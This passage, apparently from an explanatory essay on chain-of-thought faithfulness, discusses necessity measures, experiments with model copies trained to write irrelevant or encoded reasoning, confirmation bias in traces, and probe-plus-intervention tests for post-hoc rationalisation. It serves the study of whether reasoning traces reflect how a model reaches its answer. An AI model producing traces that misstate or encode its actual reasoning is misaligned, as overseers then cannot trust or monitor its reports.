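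If p is 0.9 and q is 0.05, necessity is 0.93. If both are 0.9, necessity is 0 because the trace made no difference. The measure exaggerates small differences when the model is very confident. With p at 0.99 and q at 0.90, necessity is 0.83, although the model would nearly always give the same answer without a trace.

On all three tasks, necessity fell further during training for the copy that saw the answer than for the control. But this was an easy case to detect, because the answer remained in the prompt when the researchers removed the trace, so the model could copy it. The experiment doesn't show that the measure would detect a model that settled on an answer by itself.

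Liu and colleagues also trained a copy to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before the right answer. A second measure, which replaces the trace with an irrelevant one of the same length, detected this. A third copy wrote its steps in a code, and rewording those steps disrupted its answers. The measures didn't always give the expected results, partly because these two copies were hard to train without losing accuracy.

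### What an early answer shows

An answer that a probe can predict before the trace begins may still be tentative, as in the Python question and the anachronism results. A hint can also make an answer more likely without determining it. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes hints that change how often a model gives an answer, even when its trace doesn't mention them. If a hint raised an answer's frequency from 30% to 60%, for instance, the rest of the process would still decide many cases.

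A tentative answer can influence the reasoning that is supposed to test it. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) estimated a model's initial belief from the probabilities it gave each option when it answered without a reasoning trace. They looked mainly at Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the initial belief was strong, the traces were shorter, contained fewer reasons against the other options and more often supported the original choice. Weaker beliefs changed more easily. These are correlations, and some beliefs may have been strong just because the answer was obvious, but a trace that agrees with an early answer may not be an independent check on it.

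Researchers can tell a tentative answer from a fixed one by combining a probe with an intervention. If a probe predicts 9 at the start and the model still answers 9 after researchers change the remainder to 3, the steps probably didn't determine the answer. If the model switches to 3, its first guess was tentative and it followed the steps. This is the test suggested earlier for the writer of text D.

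The model may also have derived a fixed early answer internally, as it did with Austin, rather than guessed it. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful, as it would be if it described the method the model had used internally.

If removing the trace does change the answer, that doesn't show that the trace describes the method. The copy trained to write about unrelated puzzles was meant to need the tokens but not their content. A model that needs the content may still use it in a way the text doesn't explain, as the program with the list of Catalan numbers does.

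### When the author is unavailable

None of these tests works on a text alone. Probing and steering require the model's weights, and cutting or editing a trace requires at least a way to make the same model continue from the altered text. A developer has neither for a forum post or a textbook solution. The developer could cut text B short, give it to a different model and see whether the answer changes, but this would test how that model uses the text, not how the writer got to 9.

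For model-written text, the developer also needs the original prompt. For example, rerunning the model without the hint that STaR deletes tests a different situation from the one that produced the text. If the service that supplied the text showed only a summary of the trace, the developer has no original trace to cut.

Developers who generate their own training data can run these tests before they discard the model, prompts and full traces. They could also test a sample to estimate how often a model rationalises on a given kind of problem. That rate would give the probability that the answer came first in another solution from the same model on the same kind of problem. It wouldn't apply to a different model or to human writers.
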